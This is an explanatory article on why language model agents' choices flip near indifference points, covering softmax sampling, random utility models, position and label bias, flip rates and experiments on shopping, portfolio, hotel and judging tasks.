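# Choice instability of language model agents near indifference points

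## What a near-tied choice is and how a language model agent makes it

A language model agent is a program that lets a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, take actions such as picking a product, running a search or sending an email. Many of its decisions are between options of nearly equal value. In these cases, a detail that doesn't affect the options' value, such as which one the page lists first, can determine which one the agent chooses. Choice instability is the tendency of an agent's choices to change with such details. It matters to anyone who delegates purchases to an agent, compares models on a test or tries to repeat a safety experiment.

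In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) tested seven models as shopping assistants. Each model received two product cards with a name, price, star rating and description, and had to answer "Left" or "Right". In one control condition, the two products were identical and cost the same. All seven models chose the first card almost every time, so reversing the cards moved the recommendation to the other product. The researchers then made one product 2% more expensive, a difference of $2.60 on a $130 pair of headphones. This was enough to overcome the position preference of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, which chose the more expensive product in only 2% of trials across both card orders. The smaller GPT-4o mini still chose it in 47% because it continued to favour the first card.

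### From text to a choice

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. From the text so far it computes a score for every token in that vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A formula named softmax converts them into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which the operator sets. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

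When the answer has to be "Left" or "Right", the odds between the two words depend only on the difference between their logits, divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 1, "Left" gets about 95% of the probability that the two words share if its logit is higher by 3, and 55% if it is higher by 0.2. Lowering the temperature increases the effect of the same difference. At a temperature of 0.1, dividing 0.2 by the temperature gives 2, so "Left" gets 88%. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the token with the highest logit. Greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, always picks that token.

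Greedy decoding removes randomness by always choosing the token the model scores highest, so the output doesn't show how close the choice was. The logit margin is the difference between the model's scores for its two most probable next tokens. Under greedy decoding, a margin of 0.001 produces the same word as a margin of 10, but a slight shift in the scores can change the word when the margin is 0.001.

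Economists have used the softmax formula since the 1970s to describe how people choose. Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that softmax sampling is mathematically identical to the conditional logit model, in which a chooser adds a random shock to the value of each option and picks the option with the largest total. The logits correspond to the values, and the temperature sets the size of the shocks. Economists have to infer people's values from many choices, but they can read the logits directly from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

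A model's score for an answer label may reflect more than the option behind it. Buchanan and Foster had models choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, by answering A or B. To infer what the models valued, they regressed the logit gap between the two letters on the differences in return and risk, with a constant for any pull towards the first option. Part of the gap therefore comes from the portfolios and part from their order, and if the portfolios contribute little, the order can determine which letter scores higher.

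That experiment allowed one token per answer. Many agents write out their reasoning first, choosing each token by the same procedure. The reasoning usually settles on one option before the agent gives its final letter, so the margin at that letter is wide. The near-tie occurs earlier, at a word where the reasoning could still have gone on to favor either option.

### The agent loop

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) uses the word "agent" only for a language model that acts through tools, which are other programs it can call, for example to look up a forecast or send an email. The model calls these tools in a loop. A surrounding program puts the user's request and a description of the available tools into the model's input. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a search for headphones under $150. The program runs the search and appends the results, which researchers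 call an observation. The model then processes the whole record and writes the next step, and so on until it produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit.

On each pass through the loop, the agent chooses which tool to call, what to search for, which result to open, and whether to stop. Some of these choices have a clearly preferred option, while others are nearly tied. Each choice becomes part of the record that the model uses to make later ones, so a near-tied choice early in a task can change the options the agent faces afterwards.

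### Value, gaps and flips

An option's value to an agent here means a pattern in the agent's choices. X has a higher value than Y if the agent picks X over Y more often than the reverse, across both orders of presentation and several wordings. How lopsided the choices are, or how much money it takes to even them out, indicates the size of the difference. This definition makes no assumption about inner experience.

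Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this idea on a large scale in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and had 23 models choose between pairs of them, in both orders and usually ten times. They then fitted an average value and a spread of values to each outcome, so that the chance of a model choosing one outcome over another depended on the difference between their averages relative to their spreads. This scheme fitted the choices of larger models better, which the researchers took as evidence that values emerge in a meaningful sense.

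Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, separate what an agent values from how those values become choices. Their model has one set of parameters for preferences and another for such things as the precision of choices, a habit of repeating the previous action, and lapses unrelated to value. They add that a good fit does not imply that the language model computes any values internally. Studying instability does not require assuming that it does. The separation is useful because the same change of answer can come from a weak preference or from an unreliable way of turning preferences into answers.

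The value gap is how much more the agent values one option than another, as inferred from its choices. The user may value the options quite differently.

The indifference point is the value of an attribute, such as price, at which the agent picks each of two options half the time. It depends on the set-up as well as the products. When Buecheler and colleagues added "Only a few left in stock" to one of two matched headphones, GPT-4o chose each equally often at a premium of 6.1% if the labelled product came first and 0.9% if it came second. They also warn that an even split does not always indicate indifference. An agent that always picks the first product will also choose each one half the time if it sees both orders equally often.

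A near-tie is a choice whose value gap is small compared with the noise or bias acting on it. The same gap in dollars can therefore be a near-tie for one model and not for another. A 2% premium decided GPT-4o's choice but left GPT-4o mini close to an even split. Buchanan and Foster found that moving a portfolio in the menu, or adding a clearly worse third one, changed how strongly the models preferred one portfolio to another but mostly left the ranking unchanged. These changes affected which portfolio the models chose only when they were nearly indifferent.

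A trivial perturbation is a change to the input or the computation that gives no reason to choose differently. Researchers have used several:

- order: reversing the list, or swapping the labels A and B;
- wording: rephrasing the request, changing its format or adding irrelevant text;
- seed: changing the number that starts the random generator from which the program draws tokens;
- arithmetic: running the same calculation on other hardware or in another sequence, so that rounding errors differ in the last digits.

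People can disagree about whether a change is trivial. If a search engine puts better products at the top, a shopper has some reason to favour the first result. The order gives no such reason when an experimenter has shuffled the list and the agent has no reason to think it was ranked.

A flip is a change in the option chosen, regardless of its label, after a trivial perturbation or a plain repeat. An agent that answers "Left" both before and after the options swap places has therefore flipped. The flip rate is the share of decisions that flip under a stated perturbation. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), for example, reports the percentage of questions whose answer changes between the original order and a shuffled one. A flip rate for reordering cannot be used as the rate for a new seed, because the two disturb the choice in different ways.

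### Four situations behind the same answer

We cannot tell from a single answer of "A" why the agent gave it. Even if the answer flips, the agent may be indifferent, be unable to compare the options, lack a fact that would decide between them, or have a clear preference that some bias overrides.

Indifference is the most harmless of these. The test prompts in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) include a user who is indifferent between vivid and muted finishes. An agent choosing a lamp for that user can take either finish, and nothing is lost if it chooses differently tomorrow. Models show something similar in their own choices. Mazeika and colleagues report that when GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car. They interpret the constant "A" as a learned way of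 expressing indifference when the question allows no tie. In support, they show that counting such answers as an even split helps the fitted values predict choices left out of the fit.

An agent that cannot compare two options will also answer "A" every time or waver between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and to many people it does not seem to be. This is the small improvement argument, and it also provides a test, which is to improve one option slightly and see whether the tie breaks. Mazeika and colleagues varied the sum of money by thousands of dollars, which is too coarse for this test. If $3,100 also failed to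 beat the car in both orders, the reason could be that the options are incomparable, or that the agent's bias towards "A" outweighs the extra $100.

The stakes can differ greatly between these two situations. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) illustrate this for people, rather than models, with a runaway trolley. Someone choosing whether to spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag has no reason to favour either, while someone choosing between their mother and 1,000 other people has powerful reasons on both sides. A forced answer may be arbitrary in both cases, but it hides a conflict only in the second. Something like this conflict may exist in models too. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) start from circular choices, where a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over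 A. They attribute these circles to several orderings, each consistent in itself, whereas earlier work had assumed random noise around a single ordering.

Missing information is a different problem, because one option may well be better and a further fact would show which. Suppose an agent has to reserve one of two flats for a tenant, one quiet and the other close to work, and the tenant has never said which matters more. The agent's choice may flip with the order of the listings, yet the tenant will care a good deal about the result. The agent should ask the tenant, unless it can find a third flat that is both quiet and close to work. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) points out that an acceptable action can remain available even when the preferences are incomplete.

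Models often answer without pointing out that information is missing. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer, in cases where the ranking did not settle the answer. The models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when that meant choosing one item over twenty, and they seldom flagged this as an assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that apparent incomparability is only missing knowledge of this sort, so philosophers dispute the distinction between the lawyer's dilemma and the tenant's.

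In the remaining situation, one option is clearly better and the agent still picks the worse one. Wang asked a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, to send an email to 120 recipients and offered it two tools, one limited to 3 recipients and the other to 500. The model never chose the 3-recipient tool when the descriptions were plain, but it did in 20% of trials when that tool's description included praise such as "world-class". The order of the options can also lead a model to the worse one. In an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), the small model Phi-3-mini was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered "A" under all four arrangements of the options, although the correct answer, "heat", was option A in only one. In the other three, "heat" kept between 32% and 44% of the probability, and the rest went to whichever wrong answer was option A.

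These count as overridden preferences because the choice becomes steady once the bias is removed, as it did for the email tools under plain descriptions. If one influence is removed in a near-tie, the choice then depends on another small influence.

Most experiments use forced choice, which requires the agent to pick one of the listed options and allows no tie, so the answers alone cannot distinguish the four situations. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models two further answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When asked directly about their preferences, the models chose one of these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. An indifferent agent would naturally answer "Equal Preference", but "Depends" could reflect either a conflict between values or a missing fact. Telling those two apart still takes a follow-up question, such as one that adds a small sweetener to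 one option or supplies the missing fact.

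## How the flip rate depends on the gap between options

The conditional logit model belongs to a family called random utility models, which add a random error to the value of each option. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed such a model in 1927, and R. Duncan Luce published a closely related rule in 1959. If the better option is worth d more than the other, and s is the scale of the errors, the chooser picks the better one with probability

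p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/s))

This is the softmax formula for two options. When an agent answers with a single sampled token and only the options' values affect their scores, d is the logit gap and s is the temperature. Thurstone's model assumes normally distributed errors, which gives slightly different probabilities.

In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) call a choice rule "Fechnerian" if the probability of a choice depends only on the difference in value between the options. They count an option as preferred if the chooser picks it more than half the time, so a flip between two runs does not mean the preference has changed. People also often choose differently in apparently identical situations a short time apart.

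If an agent picks the better option with probability p, two independent runs disagree when one picks the better option and the other picks the worse. This can happen in two orders, each with probability p(1−p), so the flip rate for a plain repeat is 2p(1−p).

| Gap divided by noise (d/s) | Better option chosen | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |
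| 5 | 99.3% | 1.3% |

Once d/s is above about 3, each further increase of 1 in d/s divides the disagreement rate by roughly 2.7. Independent noise alone never raises the rate above 50%, so if swapping two options reverses a choice 80% of the time, something else must contribute.

Buchanan and Foster estimated how far one unit of portfolio value, equal to one percentage point of expected return before any risk penalty, moves each model's logits. They got 1.48 for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 0.039 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 1 and with position effects removed, a gap of two units therefore gives a d/s of about 3 for Gemma and 0.08 for Llama, so two runs would disagree about 9% of the time for Gemma and 50% for Llama.

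### Adding a bias towards the first option

Suppose option X is worth d more than option Y, and an agent adds a fixed amount b to the score of whichever option comes first. X then leads by d + b when it comes first and by d − b when it comes second.

Under greedy decoding, the agent picks whichever option leads. It picks X in both orders if the gap d is larger than the bias b toward the first option, but if d is smaller than b, it picks whichever option comes first. The flip rate for reordering is therefore the share of decisions with gaps below b.

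Suppose b = 0.3 and the gaps in a test set are normally distributed around zero, with the sign showing which option is better. If the standard deviation is 2, about 12% of the gaps lie between −0.3 and 0.3, and those choices flip. If the standard deviation is 0.5, about 45% of the choices flip. The agent is the same in both cases, but the second test set has a larger share of close decisions.

Agents with different biases can also have the same flip rate when they are tested on different sets. An agent with a bias of 1.2 would flip on 45% of the first test set, the same rate as the less biased agent on the second. A flip rate therefore depends on both the model and the test set. Giving two models the same questions only partly solves this problem, because the gaps between options depend on how each model values them.

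The units used to measure position bias also matter. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between 240 pairs of hotel rooms at temperature zero, then fitted a choice formula with a constant for position bias. The constant favoured the first room by 2.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 1.98 for Llama 3.3 70B. But Gemini was far more sensitive to price, so its bias was worth only about HK$100 a night, compared with about HK$960 for Llama.

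Noise and bias can act on the same choice. If two options are equally good and the bias toward the first one listed is three times the noise scale, the agent picks whichever option is listed first 95% of the time. Two runs with the same order give different choices only 9% of the time, while two runs with opposite orders do so 91% of the time. An operator who only reran the original prompt would mistake this bias for a clear preference between the options.

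Buchanan and Foster tested directly whether position matters more as the gap shrinks. They showed seven open-weight models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model favoured the same position in both. This never happened in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% where the fitted formula gave both portfolios the same value. The average logit gap, with position effects removed, was 6.1 in the first group, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third.

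The last figure also helps explain why the rate on the supposedly equal portfolios was not closer to 100%. The formula only approximates what a model values, so the model's logits can still clearly favor one of two portfolios that the formula scores as equal.

These results support the threshold rule, but the bias was not constant. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B favoured one label by more than 7 logits on average when both portfolios were identical, but its average bias was only 1.4 across the unequal portfolios that the researchers used to estimate its preferences. This may be because the model detects the tie and falls back on a learned default answer, as Mazeika and colleagues proposed for GPT-4o. The average bias of the smaller Qwen3-8B even changed direction between test sets, from 0.3 towards the first option on one set of portfolios to about 1.0 towards the second on randomly drawn ones. The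 threshold rule still applies in such cases, but b has to be the bias on the particular pair.

When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before answering, the average bias grew in all four and changed direction in one. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.17 to 2.6. The models also became more sensitive to the portfolios' values, which should make flips rarer, but in each model the bias grew by a larger factor than the sensitivity did.

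### What a flip costs

If an agent picks X in one run and Y in another, it loses the value gap d, by its own valuation, in the run where it makes the worse choice. When greedy decoding and a position bias b cause the flip, d must be smaller than b, so the loss is too. In the example with a bias of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 2, 12% of choices flip, but if the order is random, the average loss per decision is less than 0.01, compared with an average gap of about 1.6.

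The expected loss from sampling noise has a similar limit. The agent picks the worse option with probability 1 − p and then loses d, so its expected loss is d / (1 + exp(d/s)). This peaks at about 0.28s, when the gap d is about 1.3 times the noise scale s. Smaller gaps lead to more frequent mistakes but smaller losses from each one, while larger gaps make mistakes so rare that the expected loss falls again.

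The limit applies only to the agent's own loss, not to anyone else's. Reusens and colleagues estimated from the hotel choices that GPT-4o would pay HK$1,349 a night for access to the hotel club. They compared this with a survey of human guests, which gave HK$437. GPT-4o is therefore nearly indifferent between two otherwise identical rooms when one has club access and costs HK$1,349 more a night. For a typical guest in the survey, that room is about HK$900 a night too expensive. If the order of the rooms decides the booking, the guest may lose that amount even though the agent loses almost nothing by its own valuation.

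Third parties can lose even more, because a hotel that misses a booking loses the whole sale, however close the agent's decision was. The effect also depends on whether noise or bias caused the flip. Independent noise would split a thousand nearly tied bookings roughly evenly between two hotels, but a strong position bias would send most of them to whichever hotel the website lists first.

The limit also assumes that d includes the later consequences of the choice. An agent may treat two search results as equally useful even though one leads to a much worse outcome several steps later.

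### Why some choices must be close to reversing

Better training could reduce noise and bias, but some choices would still depend on tiny differences. In *Buridan's Principle*, written in 1984, Leslie Lamport considers a hungry ass between two bales of hay. If it starts close enough to either bale, it goes to that one. Lamport assumes that the ass's position at any later time varies continuously with its starting position. For any deadline, then, there must be a range of starting positions from which the ass is still between the bales when time runs out, so it can starve without starting from one perfectly balanced point.

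Lamport's general principle is that nothing can guarantee a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on a continuously varying input. This problem occurs in digital circuits when a voltage falls between the levels for 0 and 1. Engineers cannot rule out a late decision, but they can make one extremely unlikely by allowing the circuit more time to settle.

A language model picks each token after a fixed sequence of calculations, so it does not delay its output indefinitely. Its logits can change gradually, but greedy decoding must still output one token or another, so the output changes abruptly. Suppose an agent buys a pair of headphones at $100 but buys a rival pair when the price of the first rises to $150. If the price rises one cent at a time, a single cent must change the choice at some step. Training can move that step to a different price but cannot remove it while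 the agent still makes those two choices.

Buchanan and Foster looked for such a crossing by comparing a reference portfolio with a series of others that ran in small steps from a worse portfolio to a better one. All twelve models in their main experiment switched preference along every path they scored.

Randomising makes the probability of each choice change gradually as the gap changes. Under the formula at the start of this section, a small change in the gap moves the probability by at most that change divided by 4s. If s is $10, an extra cent changes the probability by at most 0.025 percentage points. With greedy decoding, the same cent could change it from 0% to 100%. The drawback of randomising is that two runs on identical input can produce different choices, with a probability that rises to one half at an exact tie.

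Even when the choice is random, each answer changes abruptly, because the program must output one token or another. With a fixed seed, a very small change in probability near the boundary can switch the answer. A different seed moves that boundary, so randomising spreads the switches over many prices.

A close choice can also lead to longer deliberation. In a note on *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport recalls a psychology paper on how long people take to choose between nearly equal alternatives. The paper's formula gave an unbounded time at exact equality, but its published curve remained finite there, and the paper never mentioned the difference. A language model agent can also write more reasoning before it chooses, but a limit on tokens or steps eventually ends the process.

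### How well the simple model fits

The match between softmax and random utility is a mathematical identity that would hold even if a model's logits were meaningless, so it is not evidence that the model has stable values. The useful test is whether one set of values explains the model's choices across many different questions.

Buchanan and Foster's formula for portfolio choices has only two terms, one for return and one for risk, yet it explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in open-weight models' logit gaps after they removed position effects. It fitted less well for some proprietary models, whose choice probabilities they had to estimate from repeated answers.

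Reusens and colleagues found that their formula fit some models' choices of hotel rooms better than others. It scored 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a scale where 0 means no better than a constant and 1 means a perfect fit. The researchers left out several smaller models because the formula explained little of their behaviour. Some of these models consistently chose the first room, and some estimates implied a preference for higher prices.

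Their experiment used temperature zero, so the error term in their formula represents features of each pair that the formula misses, rather than variation between runs. A noise scale estimated this way cannot predict how often two runs on the same pair will disagree.

The model also assumes that a new option leaves the odds between the existing ones unchanged. This assumption failed when Buchanan and Foster added a clearly worse third portfolio. For Gemma 4 31B, the addition shifted the log-odds between the original two by at least 2.7 on average, after correction for position, which is enough to reverse a close choice.

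#### Lapses and repetition

The basic formula predicts that flips almost disappear when the gap is large. At a d/s of 10, two runs would disagree less than once in 10,000 comparisons. The lapses in the model of Abels and colleagues change this, because a lapsing agent picks at random. If ε is the chance of a lapse and there are two options, the probability of choosing the better one becomes

P = (1 − ε)p + ε/2

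With a lapse rate of 4%, two runs still disagree in about 4% of cases, however large the gap between options and however clear the preference. A test set of only easy decisions would reveal these flips, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary noise among many near-ties.

Their model also adds a constant to the score of the agent's previous action. This works like a position bias, except that the agent's history determines which option benefits. If the gap is smaller than the constant, two agents with the same values and options could choose differently under greedy decoding because they took different actions in the previous round.

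Abels and colleagues fitted this model to three language models playing three games with a scripted partner. The games involved contributing to a shared fund, avoiding a collective loss and managing a limited resource. The full model predicted new choices better than a version in which the agent plans perfectly and almost always takes the highest-valued action, which supports including imperfect decision-making. However, the simpler version lacked several of the full model's mechanisms, so the comparison does not show how much lapses or repetition each contributed.

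The same experiments show why a gap measured in one setting may not apply in another. The models gave about equal weight to their own and their partner's earnings in separate one-off choices, but gave almost all the weight to their own in the games. Estimates from one game predicted choices in another game fairly well, whereas estimates from the one-off choices underpredicted the models' own earnings. Abels and colleagues also caution that they cannot uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. A small contribution to the shared fund could reflect little concern for the partner or a failure to plan ahead.

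#### More than one ordering

A more basic objection is to the assumption that each option has a single value. If a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, the gap between A and C should be the sum of the two smaller gaps, so the model should choose A over C at least as reliably as it chooses A over B or B over C. This condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, holds for every random utility model with independent errors drawn from the same distribution.

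Chawla and colleagues tested the condition on seven open-weight models by having them compare jokes, city populations, isotope half-lives, and people whom a runaway car might hit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. A single ordering with independent noise could not explain violations as large as those the researchers found, even when they held the wording and order of the options fixed.

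This does not contradict the portfolio results. Buchanan and Foster tested transitivity by checking only whether the direction of preference stayed consistent, and it did in more than 95% of cases for eleven of their twelve models. Chawla and colleagues also checked the strength of preferences. Their moral comparisons involved traits such as age, sex and occupation, while each portfolio had only two numbers.

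In Chawla and colleagues' mixture of orderings, the agent draws one ordering for each choice and then follows it with some noise. This resembles what Echenique and Tserenjigmid call random preferences, where the values vary between choices. On pairs of items held back for testing, the mixture usually predicted choices as well as or better than a single ordering. Its advantage was largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

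For the moral dilemmas, the effective number of orderings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, out of a maximum of 5. Tests on simulated data reliably recovered only up to four orderings, so the highest estimates are less certain. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could produce a similar pattern, and they have not confirmed the orderings by examining the models' reasoning or internal activity.

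If a model's choices come from a mixture of orderings, a choice can flip often without being a near-tie. Two of the orderings inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B, with a combined weight of 41%, ranked Denver third by population among 50 cities. Its main ordering ranked Denver 41st. Comparisons between Denver and a mid-ranked city could therefore go either way, even though each ordering placed the two cities far apart.

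The small improvement test can help distinguish an exact tie from a mix of opposing orderings. In an exact tie, raising the value of one option by 3s increases its share of choices from 50% to 95%. Now suppose an agent uses one ordering 60% of the time and the opposite ordering 40% of the time, each with a gap of 10s. Two runs disagree 48% of the time, almost as often as in an exact tie, but the same improvement leaves the split at about 60 to 40.

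## Option order and labels

Reversing the order of two options often changes a model's answer, and researchers explain this in two ways. The model may have no preference and take whichever option comes first, or it may slightly prefer one option but pick the other because of its position in the list. The model ends up with an option it values less only in the second case.

### Replay against reversal

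Random sampling could also explain a change of answer, so a test of order needs a comparison with repeats in the same order. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on 15 models that picked the better of two answers to a question. They repeated a sample of the prompts three times at a temperature of 1, and reversed the order of the answers across two whole benchmarks. On MTBench, a set of open-ended questions, GPT-4o gave practically the same verdict on every repeat but kept the same winner in only 76% of pairs after a reversal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched its most common verdict 96% of the time and kept the same winner in 82% of pairs. The difference was widest for the small Claude 3 Haiku on a software benchmark, where it matched its most common verdict 90% of the time but kept the same winner in only 23% of pairs.

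Noise cannot explain differences this large. If a published comparison showed each pair in only one order, its results would contain the bias, and repeating the trials would not reveal it.

Some newer results show much less instability. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), each model answered each question 33 times, 21 times with the options in one order and 12 times in the other. All 33 answers agreed in 82.7% of question-model pairs, and listing an answer first raised its share by only 2.1 percentage points. This may reflect better models or a set of questions with few near-ties, since the flip rate depends on both the model and the questions.

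OpenAI's gpt-5-mini was the exception. In follow-up questions, it favoured the first option by 15.8 points when it had to restate its answer freely, but the last option by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no. A model's position bias can therefore reverse between formats, and a correction measured in one format could worsen the bias in the other.

### The evidence for tie-breaking

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models use an option's label to break ties. For example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever option came first. In a sample of pairs where neither outcome clearly won, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Each model favoured the same label across all its weak preferences. Larger models more often chose the same outcome in both orders.

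As evidence that these answers express indifference, the researchers report that their value estimates fit better when they average both orders, which counts always choosing the same letter as an even split. But the fit would also improve if the model had a slight preference. If GPT-4o slightly preferred the car, and a pull towards "A" outweighed that preference, averaging would still produce an even split, which is a good approximation of a slight preference. The result does support the claims that order effects mostly occur where the value gap is small, and that a model with many of them can still have consistent values elsewhere.

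### The evidence for distortion

To separate a tie from a weak preference, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, compared a model's choices at two temperatures. They showed each pair equally often in both orders and sorted the results into three kinds:

- a robust preference, where the model picks the same option in both orders at temperature zero and picks it more than half the time at a temperature of 1;
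- a fragile preference, where position decides the choice at temperature zero, but one option still wins more than half the time at a temperature of 1;
- indifference, where position decides at temperature zero and the options split evenly at a temperature of 1.

Their worked example shows why a higher temperature helps. A model values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature zero it always picks the first option, because 0.2 is more than the 0.1 gap between them. The example represents a higher temperature by adding a uniform random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's value. The model then picks A 62.5% of the time when A comes first, and B 87.5% of the time when B comes first. Across both orders it picks B 62.5% of the time, which shows a preference for B that its choices at temperature zero did not.

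The researchers applied this test to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. The models chose between wall colours for a child's room and between résumés for four professions, in four tiers of quality. For the colours, every model chose by position at least 98% of the time at temperature zero. In 600 comparisons of each pair at temperature 1, eight of the twelve colour pairs and five of the twelve résumé pairs showed a statistically significant preference. At temperature zero, the models had therefore chosen the less preferred colour in about half of the presentations of those eight pairs.

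The largest preference among the colours was Llama's for hot pink over burgundy, at 65% to 35%, and the largest among the résumés was 66% to 34%. Many of the others were below 57%. The researchers had selected pairs in which neither option won consistently, so the experiment could not show a model giving up something it valued far more. The label "indifferent" depends on the number of trials. A split of 53% to 47% was not significant over 600 comparisons but would be over several thousand.

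The two accounts are similar. If a position bias flips every choice where the options differ in value by less than the bias, some of those differences will be zero and others small. *Fragile Preferences* shows that many are not zero, so order effects are not always tie-breaking, but it does not show that the losses are large by the model's own valuation.

The bias changed direction when the options got worse, which is harder to reconcile with a learned "no preference" answer. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o mini chose the first colour in 98% of trials when both were ideal for a child's room (aqua mist and soft sky blue), but in only 21% when both were harsh (onyx and obsidian). With the résumés, it always chose the first of the two best candidates and never the first of the two weakest. The larger Claude 4 Sonnet went from 91% for the ideal colours to 2% for the harsh ones. A fixed habit for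 expressing indifference should not reverse in this way. The résumé results are stronger evidence than the colour results, because each colour tier contained only one pair per model.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares each option with an implicit standard from its training data, which makes it more likely to choose the first option if that option is above the standard and less likely if it is below. They acknowledge that this explanation does not extend easily to three options. Given three plain colours at temperature zero, GPT-4o mini always chose the one listed in the middle.

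Position bias also affected how much other biases mattered. When Claude 3 Haiku compared a man and a woman with résumés from the best tier, it chose the first candidate 76% of the time when the woman came first and 34% when the man did. In the weakest tier, it chose the second candidate in at least 99% of trials, whoever came first. An audit of the weakest tier alone would have found almost no gender bias, because position determined almost every choice.

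### Position bias and the quality gap

If position mostly decides close choices, judges should be more consistent when one answer is much better than the other. Shi and colleagues found this pattern across their judges on both benchmarks, but part of the pattern follows from how they measured the gap in quality between answers.

For each model whose answers they judged, they calculated a win rate against a fixed baseline model. Let W be the share of pairs in which the judge picked that model's answer in both orders, L the share in which it picked the baseline's in both, and I the share in which its verdict flipped. On MTBench the judges could not declare a tie, so the three add up to 1. A flipped verdict counts as half a win, which makes the win rate W + I/2. The quality gap is the distance of the win rate from one half:

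gap = |W + I/2 − 1/2| = |W − L| / 2

Position consistency is W + L, which is always at least |W − L|, so it must be at least twice the gap. A gap of 0.4 therefore guarantees a consistency of at least 80% for any judge.

A gap near zero does not mathematically require low consistency. A judge could favour one model's answers on half the questions and the baseline's on the rest, in both orders, which would give a gap of zero and a consistency of 100%. Consistency was in fact lowest near a gap of zero, which is evidence that close comparisons are more vulnerable to order effects. Exceptions were common, however, and Shi and colleagues conclude that other factors matter too. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment avoids most of this circularity because the portfolios' returns and risks determined which comparisons were close. Its flip rates also rose as the comparisons got closer, from zero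 to 42%.

Disagreement among judges is another rough sign that a case is close. On more than half of the MTBench comparisons, at least 12 of the 15 judges gave the same verdict. The judges were more prone to position bias on comparisons where they disagreed. Close cases are harder to detect with a single judge, since it may repeat the same arbitrary verdict every time.

### Letters and positions

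Swapping two options usually changes both their positions and their letters. If a model always answers "A", it may be biased toward the letter or toward the first position, and the swap cannot show which.

Option order can affect choices even without letter labels. In the colour experiment, the options had no letters or numbers and the models replied with the name of a colour, yet position still determined nearly every choice at temperature zero. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, changing which letter stood for which verdict had no effect.

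Mazeika and colleagues replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, such as "Red" and "Blue", "Alpha" and "Beta", or "1" and "2". The values they inferred for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained strongly correlated across labels. This is evidence that the models' overall rankings are stable, but it provides little evidence about near-ties, because two adjacent outcomes in a ranking of hundreds can trade places with hardly any effect on the correlation.

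For an agent, it matters in practice whether an outsider can change an option's position or its label. A shop controls a product's position in its list, while the program that runs the agent usually adds the labels. Testing position and label separately takes four versions of a two-option question, so that each option appears in each place under each letter.

### Longer lists

An agent choosing a tool or a search result may face dozens of options. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave open-source models between 5 and 160 options, only one of which was correct. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, and the models increasingly picked options near the top. They still favored those options when the numbering was reversed, so a preference for low numbers cannot explain the effect.

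The researchers also measured the log-probability that a model gave to each option. As they added options, the correct answer's lead over the strongest wrong one shrank, and in some of the longest lists it became negative. The correct answer's score fell sharply, while the wrong answers' scores stayed relatively stable. Lengthening a list can therefore turn a clear decision into a near-tie, and it also strengthens the bias towards early options.

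Extra text alone does not explain the decline. When the researchers added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text to a question without adding options, Llama 3.1 8B became slightly more accurate on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. On MIMIC, a diagnosis task built from hospital records, its accuracy fell by 3.5 to 8.5 points, so length mattered there to some extent.

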